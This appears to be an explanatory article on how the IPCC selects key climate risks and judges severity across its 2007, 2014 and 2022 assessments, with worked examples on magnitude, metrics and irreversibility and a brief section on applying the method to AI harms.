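# How the IPCC decides which climate risks are "key" and which impacts are "severe", and what the method offers for judging AI harms

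## What a "key risk" is and why the IPCC looks for them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines a key risk as a potentially severe risk from climate change, which makes it relevant to judging whether human interference with the climate is dangerous. Examples include the flooding of coastal towns, the loss of coral reefs and the breakdown of food supplies. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions* (O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, 2022), part of the most recent full assessment, reports more than 120 key risks. The IPCC selects them using published criteria, such as the size of the harm and people's ability to respond, but judging what counts as severe still depends on context.

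### The panel and its authors

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science. As of January 2024, it had 195 member states. Its authors read and weigh the published literature, and the panel does no research of its own. The IPCC (2024) calls its assessments "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". They may describe the risks of a given amount of warming and the implications of possible responses, but they do not tell governments what to do.

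The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science and Working Group III covers how to reduce emissions. Key risks fall under Working Group II, which assesses impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, meaning what climate change does to people and ecosystems and how they can adjust. The group's volumes for the Fourth, Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports (AR4, AR5 and AR6) appeared in 2007, 2014 and 2022.

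Scientists write the chapters as volunteers. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the bureau of each working group selects from them, looking for a mix of disciplines and regions and of newcomers and experienced authors. For AR6, the bureaus chose 743 people from about 2,827 nominations, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet on authors. The AR6 chapter on key risks had three coordinating lead authors (from the United States, the Netherlands and Malaysia), eleven lead authors and more than a hundred contributors. Brian O'Neill and Rachel Warren had also worked on the corresponding chapter of AR5. Michael Oppenheimer, who had helped to lead that chapter, returned as a review editor, a role that involves checking that authors take criticism seriously.

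Experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments comment again on the final draft of the summary for policymakers. The AR6 Working Group II report received 62,418 comments, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet on review. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and answers along with the finished report.

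Governments then endorse the report. They approve the summary line by line in a meeting with the authors, but they only "accept" the chapters. Acceptance means agreeing, without discussing each line, that the text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view (IPCC, 2024). The criteria for key risks and the definitions of severity are in the chapters, so governments can comment on them during review but do not negotiate the wording.

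### Article 2 and "dangerous" interference

The search for key risks goes back to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty that governments agreed in 1992. Article 2, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, commits the parties to the objective of stabilising the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air at a level low enough to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where "anthropogenic" means caused by humans. Under Article 2, the world should also reach this level soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, food production to remain secure and economic development to continue sustainably.

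The treaty does not define "dangerous". Article 1 helps somewhat by describing the adverse effects of climate change as those with "significant deleterious effects" on ecosystems, on economies and societies, or on human health and welfare, but this mostly replaces the problem of defining "dangerous" with that of defining "significant". Scholars have since proposed their own definitions. A review article, *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, compares several of them and covers the provision's history.

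In AR4, the IPCC (2007) divided the task of interpretation between scientists and policymakers. Scientists assess which impacts go with which levels of greenhouse gases or climate change, and policymakers judge which of those impacts, at what likelihood, are serious enough to count as dangerous. That judgment can change as knowledge, social values and political priorities change. The key-risk chapters inform it but don't make it. *Emergent Risks and Key Vulnerabilities* (Oppenheimer, Campos and colleagues, 2014), the AR5 chapter on the subject, left societies and governments to decide what is dangerous.

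In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set the goal of holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. O'Neill and colleagues give several reasons to keep assessing key risks even with that goal in place. Efforts to meet it may fail, and people would then need to know what to prepare for. Knowing the harm at higher temperatures also shows how much harm a lower limit would avoid, and there is still debate about where below 2°C the limit should lie. A more basic reason is that temperature is only part of what makes a risk severe. A poor and badly protected population can suffer severe harm at a level of warming that a richer one would withstand.

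### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The IPCC therefore breaks a climate risk into three parts. The hazard is the physical event or trend that may cause harm, such as a heat wave or sea level rise. Exposure is the presence of people, ecosystems or assets in places where the hazard could affect them. Vulnerability is how prone they are to harm, including any lack of capacity to cope and adapt. Adaptation means adjusting to the present or expected climate to reduce harm, usually by reducing exposure or vulnerability.

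A hypothetical town of 10,000 people sits on a low coast. The hazard is a storm surge, a rise in sea level caused by a storm. The exposure is the 4,000 residents who live on ground that the water would cover, along with a clinic and the only road out. The residents' vulnerability depends on whether their houses have an upper floor, how many people are old or ill, whether they have savings to rebuild with, and whether anyone warns them in time.

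The same storm can have very different outcomes. With a warning system and shelters, most of the 4,000 residents leave and the storm mainly damages property. Without them, people drown in their homes. If earlier planners had kept the low ground as pasture, the surge would have flooded only fields.

A little arithmetic makes the point sharper. Oppenheimer and colleagues note that analysts often represent risk as a product:

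Risk = (probability of events or trends) × consequences

Suppose a surge high enough to flood the low quarter has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year and would kill 50 people in the unprepared town. The expected toll is 0.01 × 50, or 0.5 deaths a year. Warnings and shelters cut the deaths in such a flood to 5, which lowers the expected toll to 0.05. If the sea then rises and makes these floods five times as likely, the expected toll increases to 0.25, still half that of the unprepared town before the sea rose.

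In IPCC usage, risk means the potential for adverse consequences to human or ecological systems. The frequency and size of floods don't measure those consequences. Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020), in *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, point out that river management has reduced flood risk in many parts of the world, and that damage can fall even where floods become more frequent. They therefore tell IPCC authors not to write of rising "flood risk" when a study has looked only at the frequency or size of floods.

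Different risks can also have the same product of probability and consequence. An expected toll of 0.5 deaths a year fits both a town that loses one person every other year and a town that loses 50 people in a single night once a century. Few residents would regard the two as the same risk. The IPCC's criteria for key risks cover such differences, which a single average leaves out.

Adaptation can also cause harm. For example, a sea wall may protect one town but send the water into the next village. AR6 counts harm from responses to climate change as a risk in its own right. In 2000, about a tenth of the world's population lived in coastal zones less than 10 metres above sea level, so the example is relevant to many people.

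### Key risks, key impacts and key vulnerabilities

AR4 had organised its discussion around "key vulnerabilities". Oppenheimer and colleagues found that the older framework did not separate impacts clearly from vulnerability, and that it treated risk as a function of global temperature alone. In AR5 they gave each idea its own term:

- A **key risk** is a potentially severe adverse consequence, for people or for the systems that link them with nature, which arises when a climate hazard meets a vulnerable society or ecosystem that is exposed to it.
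- A **key impact** is a severe consequence.
- A **key vulnerability** is one that could combine with a hazard to produce a key risk.

In the coastal town, the lack of a warning system is a key vulnerability. The possibility of mass drowning in a future surge is a key risk, and the deaths, if the surge comes, are a key impact. Flimsy houses on the hill behind the town are vulnerable too, but the surge cannot reach them, so their weakness is not a key vulnerability for this hazard. Separating these terms helps show where someone could intervene. The town council could buy sirens, for example, even though it cannot stop the storm.

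A risk may be key because the hazard is great, the vulnerability is great, or both. It need only be "potentially" severe. According to O'Neill and colleagues, some key risks may already amount to dangerous interference, but more typically they become severe over time, as hazards intensify, as exposure or vulnerability grows, or as a response to climate change has harmful side effects. Calling a risk key therefore means that the outcome could become severe under conditions that O'Neill and colleagues try to specify, not that it will.

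AR5 condensed its key risks into a list of eight. The imaginary town would come under the first, which is the risk of death, injury, ill-health or disrupted livelihoods on low-lying coasts and small islands. AR6 sorted its much longer list into eight clusters, called "representative key risks", which include low-lying coasts, human health, food security, and peace and human mobility.

The IPCC also groups the same material more coarsely into five "reasons for concern": risks to unique and threatened systems such as coral reefs, risks from extreme weather, the uneven distribution of impacts, the global total of impacts, and large-scale singular events such as the loss of an ice sheet. They date from the Third Assessment Report of 2001, and each relates a type of harm to the rise in global temperature. The categories overlap. Oppenheimer and colleagues linked the coastal key risk to all five,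 and inland flooding of cities to two. AR6 estimates that risk passes from high to very high between 1.2°C and 2.0°C of warming for unique and threatened systems, and between 2.5°C and 4°C for large-scale singular events.

The IPCC's *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group II Contribution* (2026) keeps both groupings for the Seventh Assessment. The second chapter will cover key risks and reasons for concern, and every regional and thematic chapter has key risks on its list of topics. The report's completion date is not settled. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that governments considered in October 2026, which would finish the report between July 2028 and April 2029. In early December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget,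 but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). For now, AR6 contains the current version of the method.

### Confidence

Most findings in these chapters carry a tag in italics, such as *high confidence*. The system comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). An author team first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then uses both ratings to judge its confidence in the finding, on five levels from very low to very high. There is no formula for this step, and the team should explain in the chapter how it reached its view. The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on an opinion and grow overconfident in it, and suggests that members write down their own estimates before any discussion.

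The IPCC rates confidence separately from probability, so a team can have high confidence that an event is improbable. On the probability scale, "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent.

Confidence also does not measure how bad something would be. O'Neill and colleagues include armed conflict among the risks that would become severe and widespread under high warming combined with high vulnerability, low adaptation or both, but they have low confidence in this finding. A reader who skipped findings below high confidence would miss it. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, so a low-confidence label often marks a subject the authors thought too serious to leave out.

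The level of confidence also depends largely on how a team words its finding. Reisinger and colleagues note that authors may have high confidence that further warming will increase the risk to a system, but only medium confidence in the size of the increase.

### The interest for AI

People who assess the harms of artificial intelligence must also rank unlike harms under uncertainty. A climate author has to compare drowned people with extinct corals and abandoned villages. Someone assessing AI may have to compare a cyberattack on a hospital with small injustices to millions of loan applicants, or with the loss of human control over a powerful system, for which there is no past record. These harms have no common unit. Reisinger and colleagues say that weighing different adverse consequences of climate change inevitably rests on value judgements, including whether a risk is manageable, intolerable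 or existential, and the same seems true of AI.

The IPCC has worked on this problem publicly over several assessments, with named authors and written criteria, so critics can find the step they disagree with. That record is the main reason to study its method. But the IPCC's key risks serve a treaty objective, though a vague one, and anyone who borrows the method for AI will first have to say what the ranking is for.

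## How the 2007, 2014 and 2022 reports list the criteria

The last three assessments each used a different list of criteria to decide what is "key". For AR4, the IPCC's *Criteria for selecting 'key' vulnerabilities* (2007) explains seven criteria taken from the literature. In AR5 (2014), Oppenheimer and colleagues used five criteria for key vulnerabilities and four more for key risks. In AR6 (2022), O'Neill and colleagues used four criteria and placed three further considerations under magnitude.

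Few ideas dropped out along the way. The authors mostly regrouped them, but some of the moves affect how much an idea counts.

| Item | AR4 (2007) | AR5 (2014) | AR6 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Criterion | Key-risk criterion | Criterion |
| Likelihood | Criterion, together with confidence | Key-risk criterion, together with timing | Criterion |
| Timing | Criterion | Key-risk criterion, together with likelihood | Criterion |
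| Persistence | Criterion, together with reversibility | In both lists, together with irreversibility | Part of timing |
| Irreversibility | Criterion, together with persistence | In both lists, together with persistence | Aspect of magnitude |
| Ability to respond | Criterion, called "potential for adaptation" | In both lists | Criterion |
| Distribution | Criterion | One measure of magnitude | No entry of its own |
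| Importance | Criterion | Key-vulnerability criterion | "Overarching factor" that the chapter's authors do not judge |
| Exposure | No entry of its own | Key-vulnerability criterion | No entry of its own |
| Susceptibility to several stresses at once | No entry of its own | Key-vulnerability criterion | No entry of its own |
| Thresholds and tipping points | No entry of its own | Mentioned under persistence | Aspect of magnitude |
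| Cascading effects | No entry of its own | No entry of its own | Aspect of magnitude |

### Seven criteria in 2007

Most of the AR4 criteria name a feature that makes a harmful impact more likely to be key, such as being large, coming soon or lasting a long time. AR4 sets no weights or cut-off points. The list was also written partly for other people to use, and Oppenheimer and colleagues later described it as potentially useful to policymakers.

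AR4 divided the criteria by how far they depend on values. It called scale, magnitude, timing and persistence largely factual. It called others normative, meaning that they depend on views about what is good or fair. These were the uniqueness and importance of the threatened system, how fairly impacts are distributed among groups, how averse people are to risk, and assumptions about whether adaptation would work. It described confidence as partly factual and partly subjective, and added that even choosing which factual criteria to use involves values.

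Adaptation is among the normative items, even though whether a sea wall holds is a factual matter. The IPCC found the literature split between researchers who were hopeful about how well societies would adapt and others who stressed the social, financial and technical obstacles. The evidence was open enough that an author's general outlook could easily decide how well they expected adaptation to work.

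Another flaw in the list was that three of its seven criteria (magnitude, timing, and persistence and reversibility) refer only to impacts, although its purpose was to find key *vulnerabilities*. Timing, for example, applies to a flood that knocks down flimsy houses but not to the flimsy housing itself, which is the vulnerability.

### Two lists in 2014

Oppenheimer and colleagues said they were reorganising and further developing the AR4 criteria. They based the new version on the literature about vulnerability and on the separation of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. This separation grew out of a 2012 IPCC special report on extreme events and disasters. That report emphasised that exposure and vulnerability help determine whether an extreme event has extreme impacts, and that non-extreme events can have them too. A list mainly of impact features would miss much of this, which is probably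 why they gave vulnerability its own criteria.

The five criteria for a key vulnerability are:

- the exposure of a society or ecosystem to climatic stresses;
- the importance of the vulnerable system;
- its limited ability to cope and adapt;
- the persistence of the vulnerable conditions and the irreversibility of the consequences;
- conditions that make a society highly susceptible to several stresses acting together.

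Exposure is a precondition here, because a weakness matters only if a hazard can reach it. The last criterion covers cases such as Somalia, where violent conflict during a drought reduced people's ability to cope. It also covers societies that rely on tightly linked power, transport and health services, where one failure can cause others.

Four criteria for key risks follow: magnitude; probability and timing; irreversibility and persistence; and limited ability to reduce the hazard or vulnerability. Two of these largely repeat entries from the vulnerability list. Oppenheimer and colleagues accepted the overlap because vulnerability is a component of risk, so anything that makes a vulnerability key also bears on the risk.

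Oppenheimer and colleagues gave further reasons for revising the older approach, including that it lacked a time dimension and did not fully account for how societies change, particularly in their capacity to adapt. These criticisms were aimed at the reasons for concern, the five broad categories that relate harm to global temperature. The seven AR4 criteria already included timing and adaptation. But the team revised both frameworks together, and the criticism about changing societies matches their changes to the criteria.

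Persistence, for example, was a property of the impact in 2007, as in a near-permanent drought. In 2014 it became mainly a property of the conditions behind the risk, such as chronic poverty or insecure land rights, which people cannot quickly change. Physical persistence, such as the loss of an ice sheet, also stayed in the list.

The criterion on the ability to respond also became broader. AR4 had considered only adaptation, and Oppenheimer and colleagues added the ability to reduce the hazard itself. They reasoned that a risk is less threatening if cutting greenhouse gas emissions can still make the hazard less likely. Such cuts have much less influence on harm that is already large in the next few decades under a range of emissions pathways than on harm that becomes large late in the century.

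AR5 dropped confidence from the list of criteria. AR4 had paired it with likelihood as something that could make an impact key, but in AR5 authors attached it to their conclusion as a label. *Understanding and responding to danger from climate change* (Mach, Mastrandrea and colleagues, 2016) explains that "high confidence" in a key risk meant that the risk met several of the criteria and that multiple lines of robust evidence supported this, not necessarily that the hazard was probable. The change fits the 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues, which told authors to keep confidence separate from probability, although Oppenheimer and colleagues do not cite this as their reason.

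### The short wording in AR5

The chapter's nine criteria take up more than a page of dense text, and author teams across the whole volume needed something more compact. Mach and colleagues are a useful guide to what they used, since the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2014) names all four of them among the volume's editors. Their one-sentence version covers:

- impacts that are very large or very probable;
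- how important the threatened systems are;
- when the impacts would come, or whether anyone could undo them;
- vulnerability or exposure that lasts and adds to the risk;
- little scope for reducing the risk by adapting or by mitigation, meaning cuts in emissions.

This wording merges the two lists. In the chapter, importance is a criterion for vulnerabilities and applies to key risks only indirectly, while in the short version it applies to risks directly. Exposure is a precondition in the chapter, but the short version counts it when it is persistent. The short version also has no separate criterion for susceptibility to several stresses at once, so an author who worked only from it would have had no prompt to consider the Somali case under that heading.

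The word "or" meant that a risk could qualify by being either very large or very probable. Oppenheimer and colleagues were a little stricter. They did not require a risk to meet every criterion, but they noted that more than one usually supported the choice.

Unlike the AR4 list, the short AR5 list served as working instructions for many teams, who would have found a long list with overlapping entries awkward to apply. Mach and colleagues describe the use of key risks throughout the sectoral and regional chapters as a major innovation of AR5, which produced 142 key risks. The editors and authors developed the approach over several drafts, using reviewers' comments.

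### Four criteria in 2022

AR6 had the same need, since its key risks also came from the sectoral and regional chapters, as well as from shorter cross-chapter papers. O'Neill and colleagues presented their criteria as a refinement of the AR5 chapter. They explained in detail why they stopped judging importance but said little about why they made the other changes, so the reasons suggested here for those changes are partly inference.

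The 2022 report has no separate list of criteria for vulnerability, but it keeps vulnerability in the definition of risk and in the criterion on the ability to respond. One likely reason for the change is that IPCC authors by then routinely described a risk in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and no longer needed a second list to remind them. Using a single list also removed the repetition in the 2014 report.

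The placement of irreversibility changed most. Both earlier reports had listed it with persistence as a single criterion, but O'Neill and colleagues moved persistence to timing. They placed irreversibility under magnitude, alongside the potential for crossing thresholds and the potential for cascading effects, in which harm spreads to other sectors, groups or places. They described all three as difficult to capture and highly dependent on context, which may be why none of them became a separate criterion.

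The move could matter to anyone who counts criteria. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that a risk is generally higher the more criteria it meets. If a large forest is permanently lost, the size and permanence of the loss meet two criteria on the 2007 list ("magnitude" and "persistence and reversibility") but only one on the 2022 list, where both fall under magnitude. The practical effect is hard to know, because the AR6 authors could weight the criteria as they thought right for each case.

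The same revision gave thresholds and cascades more prominence. The 2014 report mentioned a tipping point only when explaining persistence, as something that a fishing or mountain community might reach. It covered linked failures under the criterion on multiple stresses, which concerned how susceptible a society was to those stresses. The 2022 wording concerns how far the consequences could spread, including to distant places that the original hazard did not hit.

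The likelihood criterion changed less noticeably. The 2014 report based it on the probability that a hazard would occur where people were highly susceptible and had little capacity to cope. The 2022 report based it on the probability of the adverse consequences themselves, which authors may be unable to quantify. This matches the AR6 definition of risk as the potential for adverse consequences. According to IPCC guidance (2021), the word "potential" makes incomplete knowledge a central part of the concept.

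The period considered also became more definite. In 2007, AR4 allowed that an impact in the distant future could be key if nearer events commit the world to it. Its example was the West Antarctic ice sheet, where melting ice shelves over the next 100 to 200 years might lead to an irreversible retreat over a much longer time. O'Neill and colleagues considered dangerous interference during the 21st century. AR4's wording on timing is therefore more explicit about harms that begin now but arrive after 2100.

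### What happened to distribution and importance

In 2007 an impact was more likely to be key if it fell very unevenly on different regions, income groups, sexes or ages. In 2014 Oppenheimer and colleagues made this part of magnitude, listing "distributional consequences" as one measure alongside deaths, illness, economic loss and losses of cultural importance. The word "distributional" does not appear in the four criteria of 2022. O'Neill and colleagues instead allowed authors to define a key risk for part of a system. Their example was people at the lower end of the wealth distribution, whom climate change often affects much more severely than others.

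Suppose that the 4,000 residents on low ground in the imaginary coastal town are also its poorest, and that the flood spares the richer 6,000. Under the 2007 criteria, this unequal distribution is itself a reason to call the impact key. Under the 2014 criteria, it adds to the magnitude. Under the 2022 criteria, an author could define the risk for the whole town, where the flood reaches 40 per cent of the people, or for the low-lying district, where it reaches all of them. The second choice shows the harm to the poor more clearly, but the author has to decide to assess the district separately, and none of the four criteria counts unfairness as an additional harm.

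AR4 and AR5 applied the word "importance" to the system under threat. In AR4, for example, a mountain snowpack that supplies many people downstream may be more important than an equally large one with few users. Oppenheimer and colleagues kept importance as a criterion for vulnerabilities, and thought it less subjective where the survival of a society or ecosystem was at stake.

In 2022, O'Neill and colleagues wrote that they "do not make their own judgements about the importance of particular risks", because values differ between individuals, communities and cultures and change over time. For example, people disagree about how important it is to preserve a historic building, and a commuter railway may matter much more to one household than to another. They called importance an overarching factor and used the other four criteria.

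They also changed the meaning of "importance". In AR6, it is the degree to which a risk is relevant to interpreting dangerous anthropogenic interference. A key risk is by definition one that is especially relevant to that interpretation, so using importance in this sense as a criterion would nearly have repeated the definition of a key risk. O'Neill and colleagues do not mention this problem, though it would have been another good reason to take importance off the list.

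AR4 classed both of these items, along with adaptation, as normative. By 2022 neither item was a criterion, but adaptation was part of the AR6 criterion on the ability to respond. That criterion covers cutting emissions, managing ecosystems, reducing exposure and vulnerability, and coping with the consequences. It also lists solar radiation management, which means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth, as a possible response. Judging whether a society could do these things still requires many of the assumptions that AR4 called subjective.

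### Plans for the Seventh Assessment

Governments agreed the outline of the next Working Group II report at a session in Hangzhou, China, on 24–28 February 2025. The outline, which is attached to the decision (IPCC, 2025), contains no criteria for key risks. Chapter 2 is to assess key risks "including complex, compound, cascading, reversible, irreversible and residual risks" under different levels of warming, development and adaptation. Residual risks are those that remain after people have adapted. The version the IPCC posted in March 2026 has the same wording.

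The instruction for the regional and thematic chapters is slightly different, in that it includes "transboundary" risks, which cross national borders, and omits the words "reversible" and "irreversible". These chapters must also cover how effects are distributed, with attention to human rights, equity and justice, and must consider perceptions, beliefs and values in connection with adaptation. The outline leaves open whether distribution or values should help decide which risks are key. Chapter 2 will also draw lessons from other approaches to risk assessment, which gives its authors an opportunity to revise the criteria.

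Experts could comment on a first draft of the report from 9 October to 4 December 2026, according to *Engage*, a notice from the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC (USAA-IPCC). The Norwegian Environment Agency explained in its call for comments, *Gi innspill til FNs klimapanel sin andre delrapport* (2026), that reviewers had to register to see the text. In a letter about the parallel Working Group I draft, the IPCC told recipients that the draft was confidential under its procedures and that they must not distribute, cite or quote it. The same procedures presumably apply to Working Group II. As of 5 December 2026, the public documents do not show whether the draft keeps the four criteria of AR6.

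Experts and governments will comment on the next draft, so the wording may change again. According to Carbon Brief, the dispute over the timetable is about whether all three working groups should publish in time for the second global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement due to conclude in 2028.

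## Magnitude, irreversibility and likelihood

The criteria in AR4, AR5 (for key risks) and AR6 all list magnitude first. In AR6, the IPCC defines it as how strongly a risk would affect particular dimensions of a system if it materialised. Magnitude is therefore separate from likelihood, and an author can judge how bad a flood would be before asking how probable it is.

### How much of a system, and how badly

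Magnitude depends partly on pervasiveness, or how much of the system the harm reaches, by area or population. It also depends on degree, or how badly the harm affects whatever it reaches. AR4 made much the same distinction between "scale" and "intensity". In the imaginary coastal town of 10,000 people, a slow flood that ruins the carpets of all 4,000 residents on low ground would be pervasive but mild. A fast surge that drowns everyone in one street would be far worse in degree, though it might reach only 60 people.

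The size of the system also matters. The flood on low ground reaches 40 per cent of the town, or 4,000 people. A drought that reaches 1 per cent of a country of 50 million affects 500,000. The flood is more pervasive but the drought has many more victims, so an author needs to report both the percentage and the number.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) shows how to report pervasiveness and degree separately, using a table on transporting spent nuclear fuel 1,000 miles by train. Each cell gives the probability that at least a certain number of people will receive at least a certain dose of radiation. The probability is about 1.8 in a million for 10 people and a dose of 100,000 units, about 2.6 in a million for 1,000 people and 1,000 units, and about 6 in a million for 100,000 people and 10 units. Multiplying people by dose gives one million each time, so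 a table of total doses would not distinguish 10 people receiving a large dose from 100,000 people receiving a small one.

The IPCC usually assesses the additional harm from climate change. For food security, AR6 suggests measuring changes in consumption, access or prices, and the magnitude is the part of those changes that climate change causes. If the price of bread rises 30 per cent and a climate-related harvest failure accounts for a third of the increase, the author assesses that third. Vulnerability still matters, because a 10 per cent rise may be a nuisance to one family and mean missed meals for another.

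### Choosing what to count

The degree of an impact has no natural unit. When the IPCC wrote AR4, money was the most widely used quantitative measure. Economists may add up lost income, estimate the cost of defending a coast, or ask what people would pay to avoid a loss. Other researchers count the people who die, fall ill, go short of food or water, or have to move. For ecosystems, they may count the species lost or estimate the extinction rate.

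The IPCC thought a qualitative ranking more suitable for some losses. People can say that losing a burial ground would be worse than losing a sports field without putting a price on either. AR4 mentions cultural and national identity, heritage sites and biodiversity as examples. Biodiversity appears twice because researchers can also count species. Counting species gives the last tiger and an obscure beetle equal weight, which many people would not accept.

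The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), the annual report of a disaster database at the University of Louvain, has separate top-ten lists for deaths, people affected and economic damage in 2025. The costliest disaster was January's wildfires around Los Angeles, which killed 30 people, according to *The invisible costs of wildfire disasters in 2025* (2026), an article from UNDRR, the UN's office for disaster risk reduction. The table compares the fires with three disasters in poorer countries.

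| Disaster in 2025 | Rank by damage | Rank by deaths | Rank by people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles wildfires, United States | 1st ($53 billion) | Outside the top ten (30) | Outside the top ten |
| Cyclone Ditwah, Sri Lanka | 10th ($4.1 billion) | 6th (823 dead or missing) | Outside the top ten |
| Mokwa flood, Nigeria | Outside the top ten | 4th (1,100 dead or missing) | Outside the top ten |
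| Drought, Syria | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten | 1st (16.2 million) |

The fires cost about 13 times as much as the cyclone, but the cyclone killed about 27 times as many people. Ranking the disasters by dollar losses would put the Los Angeles fires far ahead of the Sri Lankan cyclone and might miss Mokwa. Much of the difference in cost comes from property prices, because a family in a poor town can lose everything it owns and add little to the total.

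Dividing the damage by the size of the economy helps somewhat. AR6 recorded high costs relative to gross domestic product (GDP) on small islands and in Guatemala and Belize, where the dollar totals might look small next to those in the United States. But this measure still gives little weight to people who own almost nothing, wherever they live.

Death counts are also incomplete. EM-DAT seldom receives figures for deaths from drought, so Syria's absence from that top ten may reflect missing data. One estimate puts excess deaths in Somalia at about 71,100 over 30 months of drought and famine between 2021 and 2024. Heat deaths enter the statistics late. EM-DAT recorded 16,607 deaths from all disasters in 2025, while a provisional study of European cities alone found 16,469 preventable heat-related deaths that summer. A ranking by deaths may therefore give too much weight to sudden disasters,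 because their victims are easier to count.

Money is also a poor measure of what nature does for people. Oppenheimer and colleagues write that Australia could lose A$5.4 billion in tourism income if its coral reefs declined severely. That figure leaves out the protection reefs give against waves and the value people place on reefs they will never visit. They note that global economic models include such losses very crudely, if at all.

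To avoid converting everything into one unit, Kaplan and Garrick suggest treating damage as having several dimensions, such as lives and property, and giving the probability of each combination of losses. This preserves the information, but if one disaster kills more people and another destroys more property, someone still has to decide which is worse. AR6 sets no common metric, and its author teams chose their own measures, with numerical cut-offs in some cases.

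### Three meanings of "irreversible"

AR6 treats irreversibility as one aspect of magnitude, so a permanent loss counts as worse than a temporary one of the same size. But the meaning of irreversibility is often unclear. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) found 91 scientific articles that used irreversibility or reversibility as a substantive idea, and about three-quarters of them didn't define it.

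The IPCC reports use "irreversible" in at least three ways:

- nothing can ever undo the change;
- the change will not reverse within a stated period;
- nothing can replace what people have lost or compensate them for it.

Most changes to the physical climate are irreversible only relative to a period of time. Buhr and colleagues quote the glossaries of the last two assessments, which set that period differently. In AR5, a change counts as irreversible if natural recovery takes much longer than the change itself took, whereas in AR6 recovery has to take much longer than "the time scale of interest".

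Suppose a forest burns down in a week and needs 60 years to grow back. The loss is irreversible by the AR5 comparison because recovery takes far longer than the fire did, although AR5 also gives the periods of interest as centuries to millennia. The AR6 wording is clearer, but someone has to choose the period, and that choice depends on whose interests count. A logging company with a ten-year plan would call the loss irreversible, while a historian of the region might not.

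Both glossaries refer to recovery through natural processes, which leaves out anything people might do to help. In the AR5 key-risk chapter, by contrast, Oppenheimer and colleagues equate irreversibility with being unable to replace a system or compensate for its loss, which depends heavily on what people can do and what they would accept.

Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible change, though AR4 more cautiously listed it among impacts that are irreversible "at least on time-scales of many generations". Whether anything can replace a lost species depends on what people valued in it. Another insect may be able to take over pollinating a crop, but there is no substitute for a species that people cared about for itself.

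Coral reefs are harder to classify. Oppenheimer and colleagues cite the degradation of warm-water reefs as an example of irreversible damage. Yet a dead reef might recover if the same corals survived elsewhere and the water cooled enough, so the claim makes most sense over decades or centuries. Some of what the reef provided can be replaced at a cost, since a sea wall can break waves and a government can pay fishing families. But an analysis of 89 studies of many kinds of damaged ecosystem found that restoration increased biodiversity by 44 per cent and ecosystem services by 25 per cent, and still left those services below the level of intact ecosystems.

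Authors need to specify what is irreversible, because a flooded island may lose some things permanently and others only for a time. AR4 lists the loss of unique cultures among irreversible impacts, citing small island nations that the sea may cover and Inuit communities that depend on sea ice. An island's houses can be replaced on higher ground, and its land might emerge again if the sea fell thousands of years later. Its culture might survive in exile if enough people moved together and kept their language and customs, but if they scattered, the return of the land would not bring it back.

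Outsiders also have difficulty judging whether compensation is enough. The legal scholar Sunstein (2018) observes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that a loss may be irreparable because nothing people can do about it is enough, and that outsiders may never know whether this is the case. For example, an offer of land and money might satisfy some islanders but insult others.

Judging reversibility over long timescales can obscure losses of this kind. Buhr and colleagues point out that melting ice may be reversible over geological time, but species die out in the meantime. Calling the whole change reversible would treat those species as dispensable. The same objection applies to the island, whose culture could not be recovered even if the sea level returned to normal.

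### Why permanence should count

The economic argument for giving irreversibility extra weight is that an irreversible choice removes the freedom to change course. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, traces it to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest or keep it for recreation. If the authorities don't yet know what the forest is worth, they should count the loss of the chance to decide later against logging now. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

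In an invented example, logging the forest today would earn $60 million. The intact forest is equally likely to be worth $100 million or nothing, and research will determine which within a year. The intact forest's expected value is $50 million, so a simple comparison favours logging.

Waiting changes the result. If the forest proves valuable, the authorities keep it and have $100 million. If it proves worthless, they log it a year late and earn, say, $55 million. The expected value of waiting is

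0.5 × $100 million + 0.5 × $55 million = $77.5 million,

which is $17.5 million more than logging at once. The advantage comes from being able to use the new information. If a felled forest grew back quickly and cheaply, the authorities could log now and correct a mistake later, and waiting would gain them little. It would also gain them little if research could never tell them what the forest was worth.

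Option value supports spending more to prevent an irreversible harm while knowledge is improving. It is a weaker reason for calling the harm itself more severe, because the authorities' loss of flexibility is not what hurts someone who has permanently lost a home. Two other reasons bear more directly on severity: a permanent loss affects people for much longer than a temporary one, and some lost things have no equivalent. Sunstein argues that people do not value a species or a wild river in the way they value money, and that calling its loss a "cost" misses this. He does not conclude that such things are infinitely valuable, since people trade them against other goods all the time.

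Sunstein suggests that when environmentalists call a change irreversible, they usually mean that it is large, for the worse, and permanent or nearly so. He accepts that every event is irreversible in a stricter sense, because time runs in one direction. An afternoon spent playing tennis is gone for ever, and so is a broken refrigerator, even if the owner buys another. Many changes can also be reversed at some cost, so it is often more useful to ask how much it would cost to restore the earlier state.

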